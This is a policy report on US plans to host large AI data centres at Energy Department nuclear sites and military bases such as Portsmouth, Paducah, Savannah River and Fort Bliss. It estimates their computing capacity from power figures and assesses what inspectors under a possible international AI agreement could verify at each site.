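# Military Bases and National Laboratories as Hosts for Large AI Data Centres, and What Outsiders Can Verify There

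## The sites, the computing and what a verifier must find out

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of specialised chips used to develop and run artificial intelligence models. Most are on private land. Since 2025 the United States government has also offered companies land at nuclear sites, national laboratories and military bases to build them, and other governments have put AI computing at similar sites.

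Military bases and national laboratories had fences, guards and secrets long before anyone thought of putting AI there. Their security would complicate a kind of international agreement that does not yet exist but that some researchers have begun to draft, in which states would limit their AI development and check one another's compliance. The verifier is the body that does the checking, whether a foreign government or an international inspectorate, and the host state is the country where a site lies. A host state might comply fully with such an agreement and still refuse to let the verifier walk through a nuclear weapons plant to inspect a computer hall next door.

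### Training and serving

The chips are graphics processing units and similar processors, which do many simple calculations at once. Computing power is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. The H100 has been on sale since 2022.

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, thousands of chips adjust these weights over weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. The chips have to share their corrections after each small step, so a training cluster needs very fast links between them. Once training is finished, the operator copies the weights onto chips that compute answers to users' requests. This is called serving, or inference, and a fairly small group of chips can do it on its own.

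*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only a thin connection out of it. Text answers would fit through the thin connection, but training corrections would not. Without a limit like this, an owner can train on a set of chips one month and serve from the same set the next, and counting the chips will not reveal the change.

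American rules do not separate the two uses either. President Trump's July 2025 permitting order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers facilities with more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Synthetic data generation makes it harder to permit serving while restricting training. It is technically inference, because a finished model writes the text, but that text can be used to train the next model.

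### Chips and megawatts

Chips are a more direct measure of a site's AI computing capacity than electricity. They perform the computation that an agreement would regulate, and Scher and Thiergart say their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Electricity use is a rougher measure but easier to find out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement with commentary, compares the power draw of a centre with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city, with transmission lines of similar scale. Developers also tend to announce a site's power in megawatts or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) well before they say which chips it will use.

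A simple formula connects the two measures. Facility power is all the electricity that a data centre draws, cooling and losses included:

facility power = number of chips × 1.3 kW × PUE

The 1.3 kW is server power per H100. The chip itself draws 700 W, and the rest goes to the processors, memory, network equipment and fans around it. Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s is also 1.3 kW per chip. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by the power that reaches the computers, so at a PUE of 1.2, cooling and losses add a fifth to the computers' power. The servers for 10,000 H100s need 13 MW, and the whole facility needs 15.6 MW at that PUE. At the same PUE, 1 GW would supply about 640,000 H100s, and the 100 MW threshold in the July order would supply about 64,000.

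The choice of PUE hardly changes the result. The US Army wants a PUE of 1.15 or less for large AI facilities on its bases, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). At 1.15, a gigawatt supplies about 670,000 H100s. The assumed power per chip matters much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, so the same gigawatt would supply a million. That number looks too high for actual H100s, because at a PUE of 1.2 it leaves only about 130 W per chip for the rest of the server.

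Newer chips have the opposite effect because they do more computing per watt. If a site's chips did twice as much per watt as H100s, its gigawatt would be worth about 1.28 million H100-equivalents. An announced gigawatt is usually the capacity the developer hopes to reach, and the halls fill up over years. The formula therefore estimates how many H100s a given amount of power could run. To work out what is installed, a verifier also needs to know the chip model and how full the building is.

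A large electrical load could also come from cryptocurrency mining rather than AI. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and individual capacities of up to 500 MW. Judged by electricity use alone, a 500 MW mine could be mistaken for 320,000 H100s.

### Why governments offer this land

Power is the main reason for using these sites. The Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), which opened its search for developers, stressed the sites' existing energy infrastructure and the chance of quick permits for new generation, including nuclear. The department later took four of the sixteen forward, partly because of what was already built there, according to Nextgov's *Energy announces first 4 AI data center sites on federal lands*. Military bases also have room, and the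 Army is offering unused parts of nine of them.

There is little evidence that building on public land avoids local resistance, though that may also be part of its appeal. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, cites a University of Pennsylvania poll from August in which roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. She also reports that an advocacy group, Veterans for Public Lands, called for a pause on building data centres on public land shortly before the Army published its offer, so the opposition seems to be following the projects onto federal land.

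A guarded perimeter also makes it harder to walk in and steal a model's weights, which would give the thief the model without the cost of training it. Some advocates would make government help conditional on security. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW, about 3.2 million H100s by the formula above, in return for defences that could resist a foreign state. However, a perimeter does little against attacks through the network or through tampered components. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, responded to the administration's plans for military and intelligence data centres by urging the government to fund new research on hardware and supply-chain security.

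For a verifier the guarded perimeter is a plain disadvantage. The gate that stops a foreign thief stops a foreign inspector too.

### The orders of 2025 and the AI Action Plan

President Biden began the policy on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, with the executive order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The Secretaries of Defense and Energy each had to look for at least three sites to lease out for "frontier" AI data centres, which could develop a model that roughly matches or beats the best of its time. The order set a tight timetable, with construction to begin by the start of 2026 and full operation by the end of 2027.

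Applicants had to describe the training work they planned. Tenants had to pay all the costs and procure enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour. They also had to follow security standards that covered model weights, report who was investing, and sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating the models they developed or ran at the site.

Section 4 of the July order revoked the January order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the new order, gave as the reason that the old one would have burdened projects with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). This also ended the conditions on training plans, investors and model evaluations, and the July order did not replace them. Individual leases may still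 contain such terms, but the government no longer has a general rule under which it learns what its tenants train. A host state that does not collect this information will find it harder to declare it to anyone else.

The July order still provides for the use of federal land. Section 9 directs the Departments of Energy and the Interior to authorise projects on sites they select, and the Secretary of Defense to lease suitable military land by competition. Agencies must also look for existing exemptions from environmental review that could speed construction. The federal permitting council can publish qualifying projects and their review schedules on a public dashboard, which may help outsiders.

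The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) appeared in the same month and covers both commercial and secret computing. The administration promises to make federal land available for data centres and their power plants. A separate passage covers high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The administration expects AI to process some of the government's most sensitive data, and concludes that the data centres involved must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". It recommends that the defence and intelligence agencies work with the national standards institute to write new technical standards for such centres, and that agencies make more use of classified computing. The passage gives no sites, sizes or dates.

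### Three host arrangements

A leased campus is a commercial data centre that a company builds and runs on government land. The government is often only the landlord. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Army's offer of November 2026, describes how this works on bases. The company raises its own money and finds its own customers, and the Army promises to buy neither power nor computing. The contract is an enhanced use lease, a long lease of military land that is not surplus, for which the tenant pays in money or in kind. The company normally owns the computers and decides who works in the halls, though its staff may also need permission to enter the base. The company and its customers know what runs there. The Army knows who its tenant is, because it reviews each bidder for foreign influence and must approve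 any change of ownership, but it does not necessarily know what the tenant computes.

A laboratory machine is a supercomputer or AI cluster that serves a national laboratory's own programmes, on its premises. In the usual American arrangement, the Department of Energy owns the laboratory, a contractor runs it, and public money pays for the machine. Outside scientists can apply for time on many of the unclassified machines, and foreign visitors can enter some laboratories after a review. The laboratory allots the time, so its managers know each project's share, and much of this information becomes public when the work is open science. A laboratory machine may well end up near a leased campus, since the Energy Department advertised the research facilities on its sites as a reason for companies to come.

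A classified hall is a computing facility inside a restricted area, used for secret work. An agency, or a contractor acting for it, owns the computers. Only people with a security clearance and a reason to be there may enter, and only the agency and those it clears may know what the computers run. The number of chips may be secret too.

The lease alone does not determine which of these a site is. Holland & Knight report that the Army would most like its nine bases to host hardened, physically isolated campuses, built to the intelligence agencies' construction standard and fit for Top Secret work. Ordinary large-scale AI facilities are its second choice. A campus of the preferred kind would be private property on leased land, with a classified hall inside. The company would own the machines, and its customer would decide who may know what they do.

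### The verifier's questions

A verifier must find out whether a site has AI computing, how much it has, and what it is used for. How hard these questions are to answer depends first on whether the host state has declared the facility, that is, reported it under the agreement.

At a declared facility, the verifier starts from the host state's own figures. Inspectors can count the chips, compare the count with the declaration and install cameras to check that none leave. It is harder to find out what the chips are used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the data centre keeps a register of its work, the verifier tests samples of it, and the two then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. They rate this as difficult, and say the great majority of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone can use them.

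The verifier has to find any undeclared facility, which *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls "dark compute". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and news reports as possible leads, with inspections of suspect places to follow them up. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to relying on spotting a secret building. The number of large data centres supports their approach. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Several smaller clusters can also train one model together, and a cluster of 5,000 H100s, the size that Scher and Thiergart give as an example, would draw only 7.8 MW.

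Bases and laboratories add a case in between, which is undeclared computing at a declared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of hidden rooms inside an AI data centre. On a military base, the hidden room could be any building with a good power supply. The site may already use enough electricity for other purposes to hide a few extra megawatts. On-site generation makes detection harder, because its output need not appear in a utility's records. The Army will consider a data centre on its nine bases only if the developer also builds a power plant.

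What the verifier must find out differs among the three host arrangements. Public solicitations and company announcements will usually show that a leased campus exists and roughly how large it is, but only the company and its customers know what it is used for. A laboratory may publish the size of its machine and many of its projects, leaving the verifier unsure how the rest of the machine's time is used. The existence, size and purpose of a classified hall may all be unknown. The verifier can try to establish them from outside the fence, or can negotiate managed access, a form of inspection in which the host state may shield its secrets as long as the inspectors still get their answer.

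## Department of Energy sites: what was chosen and where each project stands

In 2026 the Department of Energy announced plans for three very large AI campuses on or beside its nuclear sites in Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina. In late August it still had leases to complete in Ohio and Kentucky, and in South Carolina it had only chosen a company to negotiate with.

A leased campus starts with a proposal from a company. The department may then select that company for negotiations, but the company needs a signed lease to get the land. Construction would normally come after that. Readers of the announcements can easily confuse these stages. At the Ohio site, ministers and executives broke ground in March 2026, five months before a department spokesman described the lease as unfinished.

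### Sixteen sites, then four

In April 2025 the department asked developers and the public how it might use sixteen of its sites for AI. World Nuclear News' *US national labs identified as potential AI sites* lists eleven laboratories among them: Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermi, Idaho, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, Sandia, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Three are defence sites: the Pantex Plant, the Kansas City National Security Campus and the Savannah River Site. The other two, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio, are closed uranium enrichment plants.

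The department wanted the first AI computing to start by the end of 2027, but the first halls at the two largest projects should now open in 2028.

In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked four sites where it would invite private partners: Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah, Savannah River and the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee. Portsmouth was not one of them, although it now has by far the biggest project.

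Each of the four sites had its own competition. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons, issued the Savannah River call for proposals in September 2025. The department asked for Oak Ridge proposals in late October, and its clean-up office issued the Paducah call on 4 November. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) mistakenly dates all four calls to September and attributes them all to the NNSA.

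### Oak Ridge

Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that the department offered two parcels at Oak Ridge. The first was 95 acres west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, at the junction of Bethel Valley Road and Tennessee Highway 95. The second was 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park, on and around the site of K-25, a plant that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. The department briefed companies online on 15 October 2025 and asked for proposals on 27 October, with a deadline of 1 December.

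Companies sent proposals. In August 2026 Ben Williams, a spokesman for the department's clean-up office at Oak Ridge, told Pounds that the department was turning them down for now to concentrate on completing and signing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason and said the department had not decided whether Oak Ridge would host large data centres in future.

Local opposition may have played a part, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Anderson and Roane, the two counties that Oak Ridge straddles, have both adopted two-year moratoriums on data centres. Neither moratorium applies inside the city, which has its own planning rules.

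A verifier should keep both parcels on its list, since the department could reopen the competition. The department posted aerial footage of the parcels online when it was promoting them, which gives a verifier a baseline against which new roads, foundations or substations would stand out.

### Idaho

One bidder for the Idaho site has identified itself. Clayco (2026), a construction company, announced in February 2026 that it had joined a consortium led by Deep Atomic, a Swiss-American reactor designer. The consortium proposed an AI data centre at Idaho National Laboratory with its own nuclear power supply. Clayco did not state the data centre's size and said the project was awaiting the department's approval.

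There is no sign that the department has since selected anyone. *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News at the end of July, covered the projects in Kentucky, Ohio and South Carolina but did not mention one in Idaho. A month later, Williams named only Portsmouth and Paducah as the department's priorities. This evidence is weak, because a selection could have received little attention, but it is consistent with a competition that has stalled or is still open.

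The department is also looking for states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would make, enrich and recycle nuclear fuel and dispose of the waste. This process is separate from the selection of data centre sites, but the two are easy to confuse. The department received 28 applications from 26 states and shortlisted Idaho, Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma and Louisiana, according to Local News 8's *Idaho among finalists for DOE's Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus project* (2026). In December 2026 it went ahead with Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee. *Idaho continues negotiations for nuclear lifecycle innovation campus* (Mullenix, 2026) reports that talks with Idaho continue.

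That decision does not settle the status of the AI data centre at the laboratory. The two programmes could still overlap, because the department has said that a fuel campus might include data centres, depending on the site. The choice of the three states may not be final. Mullenix writes that they will host the campuses, while Erblat and Merzbach (2026), in *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*, call them possible hosts.

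### Savannah River

NNSA (2026) announced on 20 July that it had selected Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River. The plan is for a 1 GW data centre with about 2 GW of on-site generation, which would come first from natural gas and later from nuclear power. According to MeriTalk, NNSA stressed that this was not a final lease award. NNSA and Amentum must still agree terms, and the project needs permits, safety and security reviews and other federal approvals.

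The gigawatt would supply about 640,000 H100s if it is facility power, assuming a PUE of 1.2, or about 770,000 if it is the power that reaches the computers. The power plant would have about twice the capacity that the data centre needs, and NNSA wants the project to make more power available to the public grid. A verifier who estimated computing capacity from the generators alone could therefore overestimate it by a factor of two.

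It is not clear who would use the computers. Amentum's partner for the data centre is DC BLOX, which has 23 data centres running or in development across six south-eastern states and serves cloud companies and other businesses. Neither company is known for developing AI models, so the user will probably be one of their customers. A phased lease could bring in different customers at different times.

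### Paducah

At Paducah, the department has chosen Brookfield, a New York investment firm, to lease the land and develop and operate the campus, and NextEra Energy to build and own the power supply. The project would cost more than $100 billion, all of it privately funded.

POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* describes the terms, which were set in the November 2025 call for offers. Applicants had to build, operate and eventually decommission their projects at their own expense, and secure their own grid connections. The department relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and on the Hall Amendment of 1993, which lets it lease unneeded property at sites it is closing or reconfiguring. It had invited designs with small nuclear reactors but chose one with gas and batteries.

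The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the campus at 1.8 GW, with 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. Paducah American Energy Hub's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026), the developers' announcement, distinguishes up to 1.8 GW of "utility capacity" from over 1.2 GW of "compute capacity".

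The choice between these figures changes the estimate by about a quarter. Treating 1.8 GW as facility power, at a PUE of 1.2, gives about 1.15 million H100s, while treating 1.2 GW as the power that reaches the computers gives about 920,000. The second estimate is probably closer because it uses the developers' figure for computing. Dividing 1.8 GW by 1.2 GW gives a PUE of 1.5, which would be very poor for a new campus, so the 1.8 GW probably includes some reserve.

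The developers also describe the gas plant and batteries together as 4.6 GW of dedicated generation, but batteries only store electricity. Their gigawatt rating is the maximum rate at which they can discharge, and without a figure in gigawatt-hours, readers cannot tell how long they could sustain it. Only the 2 GW of gas could supply the campus continuously.

The project has this much power because NextEra signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment to electricity customers that the White House arranged in March 2026. Companies that sign it promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation their data centres need and to pay for grid upgrades. The department expects the Paducah plant to produce more than the campus uses, with the rest sold to the regional grid.

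The planned power supply may help outsiders, because a utility would bill the campus for its electricity. The gas plant would be connected to the grid, and the campus would buy its power from a local cooperative, Jackson Purchase Energy, which would get it wholesale from Big Rivers Electric. The Kentucky Public Service Commission must also approve the supply agreement, and its proceedings could reveal the expected load and how quickly it will grow. However, utilities can ask regulators to keep such details confidential.

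The department did not name an AI company as a customer when it announced the project. Until one signs up, even Brookfield may not know what the data halls will be used for.

Williams's statement shows that the lease was still unsigned at the end of August. The developers had said in July that the deal was subject to "negotiation and execution of definitive documentation". The completion date is also uncertain, as the department expects construction to finish in 2031 and the developers expect 2032. The first parts could open in 2028, according to Investing News Network's *Historic $100B AI Hub Rises on Kentucky Nuclear Site* (2026).

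### Portsmouth

Portsmouth is the largest project and the hardest to locate on a map. On 20 March 2026 the department announced a 10 GW data centre at the former enrichment plant, near Piketon in Pike County. The developer is SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The plan included up to 10 GW of new generation, 9.2 GW of it from natural gas, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). Japan would provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade and investment agreement with the United States.

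The project gained a customer in August, when NVIDIA (2026) announced that SB Energy would build, own and operate the data centres and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. NVIDIA would be the only supplier of AI computing equipment, and would also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and support its credit.

NVIDIA gives the campus's size as 8 "IT-GW", meaning gigawatts that reach the computers. It has secured the first 4.25 GW and holds an option on the other 3.75 GW. The 8 GW is what remains for computing out of at least 10 GW of generation. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that OpenAI would take about 8 GW of the 10 GW campus. OpenAI would therefore be taking all of the computing capacity.

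At 1.3 kW per H100, 8 GW would run about 6.2 million H100s, and the first 4.25 GW about 3.3 million. Newer chips should give the site a higher capacity in H100-equivalents. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI could upgrade the site repeatedly as new generations of chips appear. Its computing capacity could therefore multiply over the years while its buildings and power draw stayed the same, and a verifier who monitored only those could miss the growth.

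#### Where the buildings would stand

The first data centres may be built on private land beside the federal site, although the department presented the project as the reuse of that site. Forster reports that SB Energy's applications to the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency to fill streams and wetlands cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant. The applications show several data centres, along with power plants, on this land, which the company has options to buy. Forster could not establish whether any of the first buildings would be on federal land. NVIDIA says only that the campus will span private and federal land.

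If the developers build everything they have announced at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River, the three campuses could power about 7.7 million H100s, four-fifths of them at Portsmouth. Most of the computing in the department's programme could therefore end up on private land rather than on land the department leases out.

#### Lease and construction

Accounts differ on whether the federal lease had been signed. In April 2026, the Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) described the campus as being on leased land, and NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* also reported that officials were leasing land to SB Energy. In August, Williams said the department still had to complete and sign the lease. All of these accounts could be correct if SB Energy had already leased part of the land,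 but Williams's statement is later and more specific, so it is safer to treat the main lease as unsigned as of August.

It is also uncertain whether construction has begun. The Department of Energy (2026) published photographs of the March groundbreaking, but that was a ceremony. The department's *FACT SHEET* on the project gave stronger evidence of progress, reporting that high-voltage electrical equipment and other items with long delivery times had been secured. SB Energy told the Ohio regulator that it planned to start building in October. In mid-November the county still wrote that construction was "expected to begin in 2026".

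OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to be ready in 2028, powered mostly by the existing grid, and the build-out to last until 2032. The new gas plants would supply the later phases.

#### What the county would learn

The county's negotiations with SB Energy may be more useful to a verifier than the federal announcements. Pike County (2026) published its proposed terms on 18 November and asked residents to comment before reaching a final agreement. The terms allow up to 17 data centre buildings. If the 8 GW were spread evenly, each building would have roughly 470 MW for its computers, enough for about 360,000 H100s.

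SB Energy would pay the county about $5.4 million a year for each building in operation, in place of property tax. If the county published its receipts from these annual payments, anyone could work out how many buildings were running. SB Energy would also pay $100 million when it closed the construction financing for each of the first, third and fifth buildings.

Outsiders could learn more from sales tax. The county wants at least a fifth of the sales and use tax it collects on computing equipment to go to a local foundation. From the foundation's income and the tax rate, an outsider could estimate a rough upper limit on the tenant's equipment spending. If Ohio exempts the project from sales tax, however, the county would instead receive a guaranteed sum per building, and this estimate would not be possible. The county and SB Energy had not agreed on any of these terms in November.

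OpenAI says it will publish a yearly report on its commitments to the area, including the project's energy and water use. A verifier could use the annual electricity figure to check their own estimate of the computing load, if the figure covered the whole campus and they had some reason to trust it.

### Fences and cleaned-up land

How hard these data centres are to inspect will depend partly on whether they stand inside or outside a security fence, and the proposed locations differ a good deal.

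Portsmouth's private parcels should be the easiest for outsiders to verify. They lie outside the former enrichment plant, the federal part of the campus, where clean-up continues. Any guards on the private parcels would be protecting OpenAI's business rather than a government secret.

Paducah is also a clean-up site. The plant closed in 2013, and the department expects to be demolishing buildings, dismantling enrichment equipment and treating groundwater until 2065. The department says the campus would take up "portions" of the site's 3,556 acres. Investing News Network's report that the developers will lease more than 3,500 acres appears to confuse the campus with the whole site. The Hall Amendment applies to land that the department no longer needs, so the campus should not sit among active secret work. But inspectors might have to pass contaminated ground or old enrichment equipment to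 reach it, and the department could have good reasons to control their route.

New nuclear work may also come to the area. Another company plans a $1.76 billion laser enrichment plant in the same county, according to WKMS's *$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed* (2026), and would have its own secrets to protect.

The larger Oak Ridge parcel is former weapons land, and 83 of its 150 acres already belong to the Manhattan Project National Historical Park. The smaller parcel is at a road junction west of the laboratory, which suggests but does not prove that it lies outside the laboratory's inner security areas.

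Savannah River and Idaho are more likely to cause trouble for inspectors, because both are working nuclear sites. Savannah River covers 310 square miles and still handles nuclear materials and waste. A campus there could be miles from anything secret or close to it, so the boundary in the final lease will matter more to an inspector than which site is chosen. NNSA insists on a security review before any lease, which suggests that it sees a risk in having commercial neighbours. The Idaho proposal is for a facility at the laboratory itself, but nobody can say whether visitors would need an escort until the department approves a location.

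### AI on the laboratories' own machines

A laboratory can also run a company's frontier AI model on a supercomputer it already has, without a new building. In 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the department on using AI for scientific research. Investing News Network reports that OpenAI is putting its reasoning models on federal supercomputers under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for applying AI to science. One of these supercomputers is Venado, in New Mexico at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

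At Los Alamos, OpenAI supplies the model and the government supplies the computer. At Portsmouth, OpenAI would be a tenant with millions of chips at its disposal. An agreement that restricted only training might not cover the work at Los Alamos, because it involves running a model that has already been trained. The laboratory could still use the same chips to train its own models.

The partnership covers energy research and national security projects, and Los Alamos could publish the results of the energy research while keeping the national security projects secret. OpenAI might not be able to tell a verifier about the secret projects, because a company can supply a model without seeing the questions a laboratory asks it.

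### The five commercial sites

The table gives the latest known status of each site where the department has sought or announced a commercial campus. Figures for computer power exclude cooling and losses.

| Site | Arrangement | Developer | Computing power | Generation | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Leased campus on parcels of 95 and 150 acres | None selected | None agreed | None agreed | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 |
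| Idaho National Laboratory | Leased campus | None known; the Deep Atomic consortium has bid | Not stated in Clayco's announcement | Nuclear, in the consortium's bid | Bid awaiting approval, February 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Leased campus, in phases | Amentum, with DC BLOX | 1 GW | About 2 GW on site, gas first and nuclear later | Selected for lease negotiations, July 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Leased campus on part of the former plant | Brookfield; NextEra for power | 1.8 GW in total, over 1.2 GW for computers | 2 GW of gas, plus up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developer selected, July 2026; lease unsigned, August 2026 |
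| Portsmouth, Ohio | Campus on private and federal land, with OpenAI as tenant for 20 years | SB Energy | 8 GW for computers, of which 4.25 GW first | At least 10 GW, mostly gas | Federal lease unsigned, August 2026; county terms not agreed, November 2026 |

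## Military bases: what was offered, to whom and on what terms

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the US Air Force and Army offered companies land for data centres at nineteen bases. The Army has chosen developers for two of them, Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. There is no public sign of a choice at the other seventeen. The Army was still negotiating both leases in May 2026, and no later report of a signature or construction has appeared.

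### The Air Force's eight bases

The Air Force started with Davis-Monthan, a base in Arizona. Early in 2025 it published a request for information, *Commercial Data Center RFI*, to ask whether companies would lease up to 620 acres there for a commercial data centre of at least 500 MW. That much power could run about 320,000 H100s.

On 15 October 2025 the Air Force invited bids to lease land at Davis-Monthan and four other bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. The land came to about 3,100 acres, nearly two-thirds of it at Edwards, according to SlashGear's *These Five US Air Force Bases May Soon Be Home To Private* (2025). Inside Defense's *Air Force planning to lease land at bases* reports that each project had to cost at least $500 million and add at least 100 MW of load. A developer could start smaller if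 it had a plan to reach 100 MW within a reasonable time.

In April 2026 the Air Force added three installations in Alaska: Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*, the offer comprised twelve parcels totalling 4,700 acres, and bids were due by 29 May.

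SlashGear expected the first deals early in 2026, but the Air Force does not seem to have announced any. In November the National Law Review said the military and other federal calls of 2025 had had "mixed results". Developers appeared wary of federal lease restrictions, environmental reviews and base security when they could build on private land. The eight Air Force bases belong on a verifier's list of possible sites, but nothing public suggests that anyone is building there.

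### Fort Bliss and Dugway

The Army invited bids in January 2026 for Fort Bliss, Dugway, Fort Hood in Texas and Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and gave bidders about a month. It announced its choices on 26 March in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (U.S. Army, 2026). Carlyle, an investment firm, would negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data centre company owned by funds run by KKR and BlackRock, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The Army called the selection conditional and the deal "not yet final".

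Task & Purpose's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* also listed Fort Hood and Fort Bragg as planned sites. But the Army named no developer for either base and offered both again in November, so the first round probably failed there.

The Army expects computing to start at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027, and at Dugway in fiscal year 2029. The Fort Bliss date looks optimistic. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that, at the end of April, the Army had not decided where the campus would get its power or whether it would connect to the public grid, and had made no formal request to the local utility, El Paso Electric.

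Army officials told the utility that they projected a demand of 3 GW at Fort Bliss. At a PUE of 1.2, that would supply about 1.9 million H100s, more than the whole Paducah campus. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, the local congresswoman, Veronica Escobar, put the project at nearly 2.5 GW, which would supply about 1.6 million H100s. The Army's announcement gives the acreage at both bases but not the power demand. If CyrusOne's Dugway campus drew as much power per acre as a 3 GW campus at Fort Bliss, it would draw about 2.6 GW. This estimate is weak because a developer can leave much of its land empty.

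### Nine bases with power plants

The Army's latest offer, dated 19 November 2026, covers nine bases:

- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Sierra Army Depot, California
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah

The solicitation is part of the Strategic Capital Initiative, which the Army began in February 2026 to bring private investment onto its land. Companies could tour the bases between 30 November and 17 December, and their proposals are due on 18 January 2027. Holland & Knight note that the Army announced the solicitation as a request for information, but that it is a formal request for proposals, which leads to a binding term sheet and then a lease.

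The Army had asked for data centres in January, but in November it asked for power plants, with a data centre as an option. It prefers projects that combine the two, and *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes it as saying that "Proposals for a data center-only will not be considered."

The Army wants the power plants because they would keep its bases running when the public grid fails. It will only evaluate proposals in which the developer can start supplying the base within one hour of an outage and continue without a break for at least 14 days. It favours proposals that could sustain this supply for up to 90 days, which matches new Pentagon rules, reported by Cook, that require most bases to be able to run on their own for at least three months. The developer must test the backup supply at least once a year. If outsiders could observe a test, they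 might learn how much power the base itself needs.

The developer must also plan to meet the data centre's full power demand within five years of signing the lease. Strategic Partnerships reports the same limit in the January offer. The limit gives verifiers a rough date by which a campus should be at full size. For a lease signed in late 2027, that would be late 2032.

Pine Bluff and Tooele already have tenants from an earlier critical-minerals round of the programme, so a data centre there would have industrial neighbours as well as military ones.

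| Offer | Bases | First lease term | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Arnold, Davis-Monthan, Edwards, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, Robins | Up to 50 years | No developer announced |
| Army, January 2026 | Fort Bliss, Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Dugway | 50 years | Carlyle chosen for Fort Bliss and CyrusOne for Dugway; leases under negotiation, May 2026 |
| Air Force, April 2026 | Clear, Eielson, Elmendorf-Richardson | No figure reported | No developer announced |
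| Army, November 2026 | The nine bases listed above | 25 years | Proposals due 18 January 2027 |

Press reports give the Army's leases as both 25 and 50 years, and both figures are right, but for different offers. Fort Bliss and Dugway fall under the January offer, which has a 50-year term. At the nine bases, the first term is 25 years, and a developer who wants a renewal option has to justify it. Jamison (2026), in *Army Issues RFP for Commercial Power Generation Under Strategic Capital Initiative*, describes a third Army offer, of 50-year leases at seven eastern bases for power plants only. The Air Force told bidders it could exceed 50 years if a longer lease would promote national defence or the public interest, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases*.

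### How an enhanced use lease works

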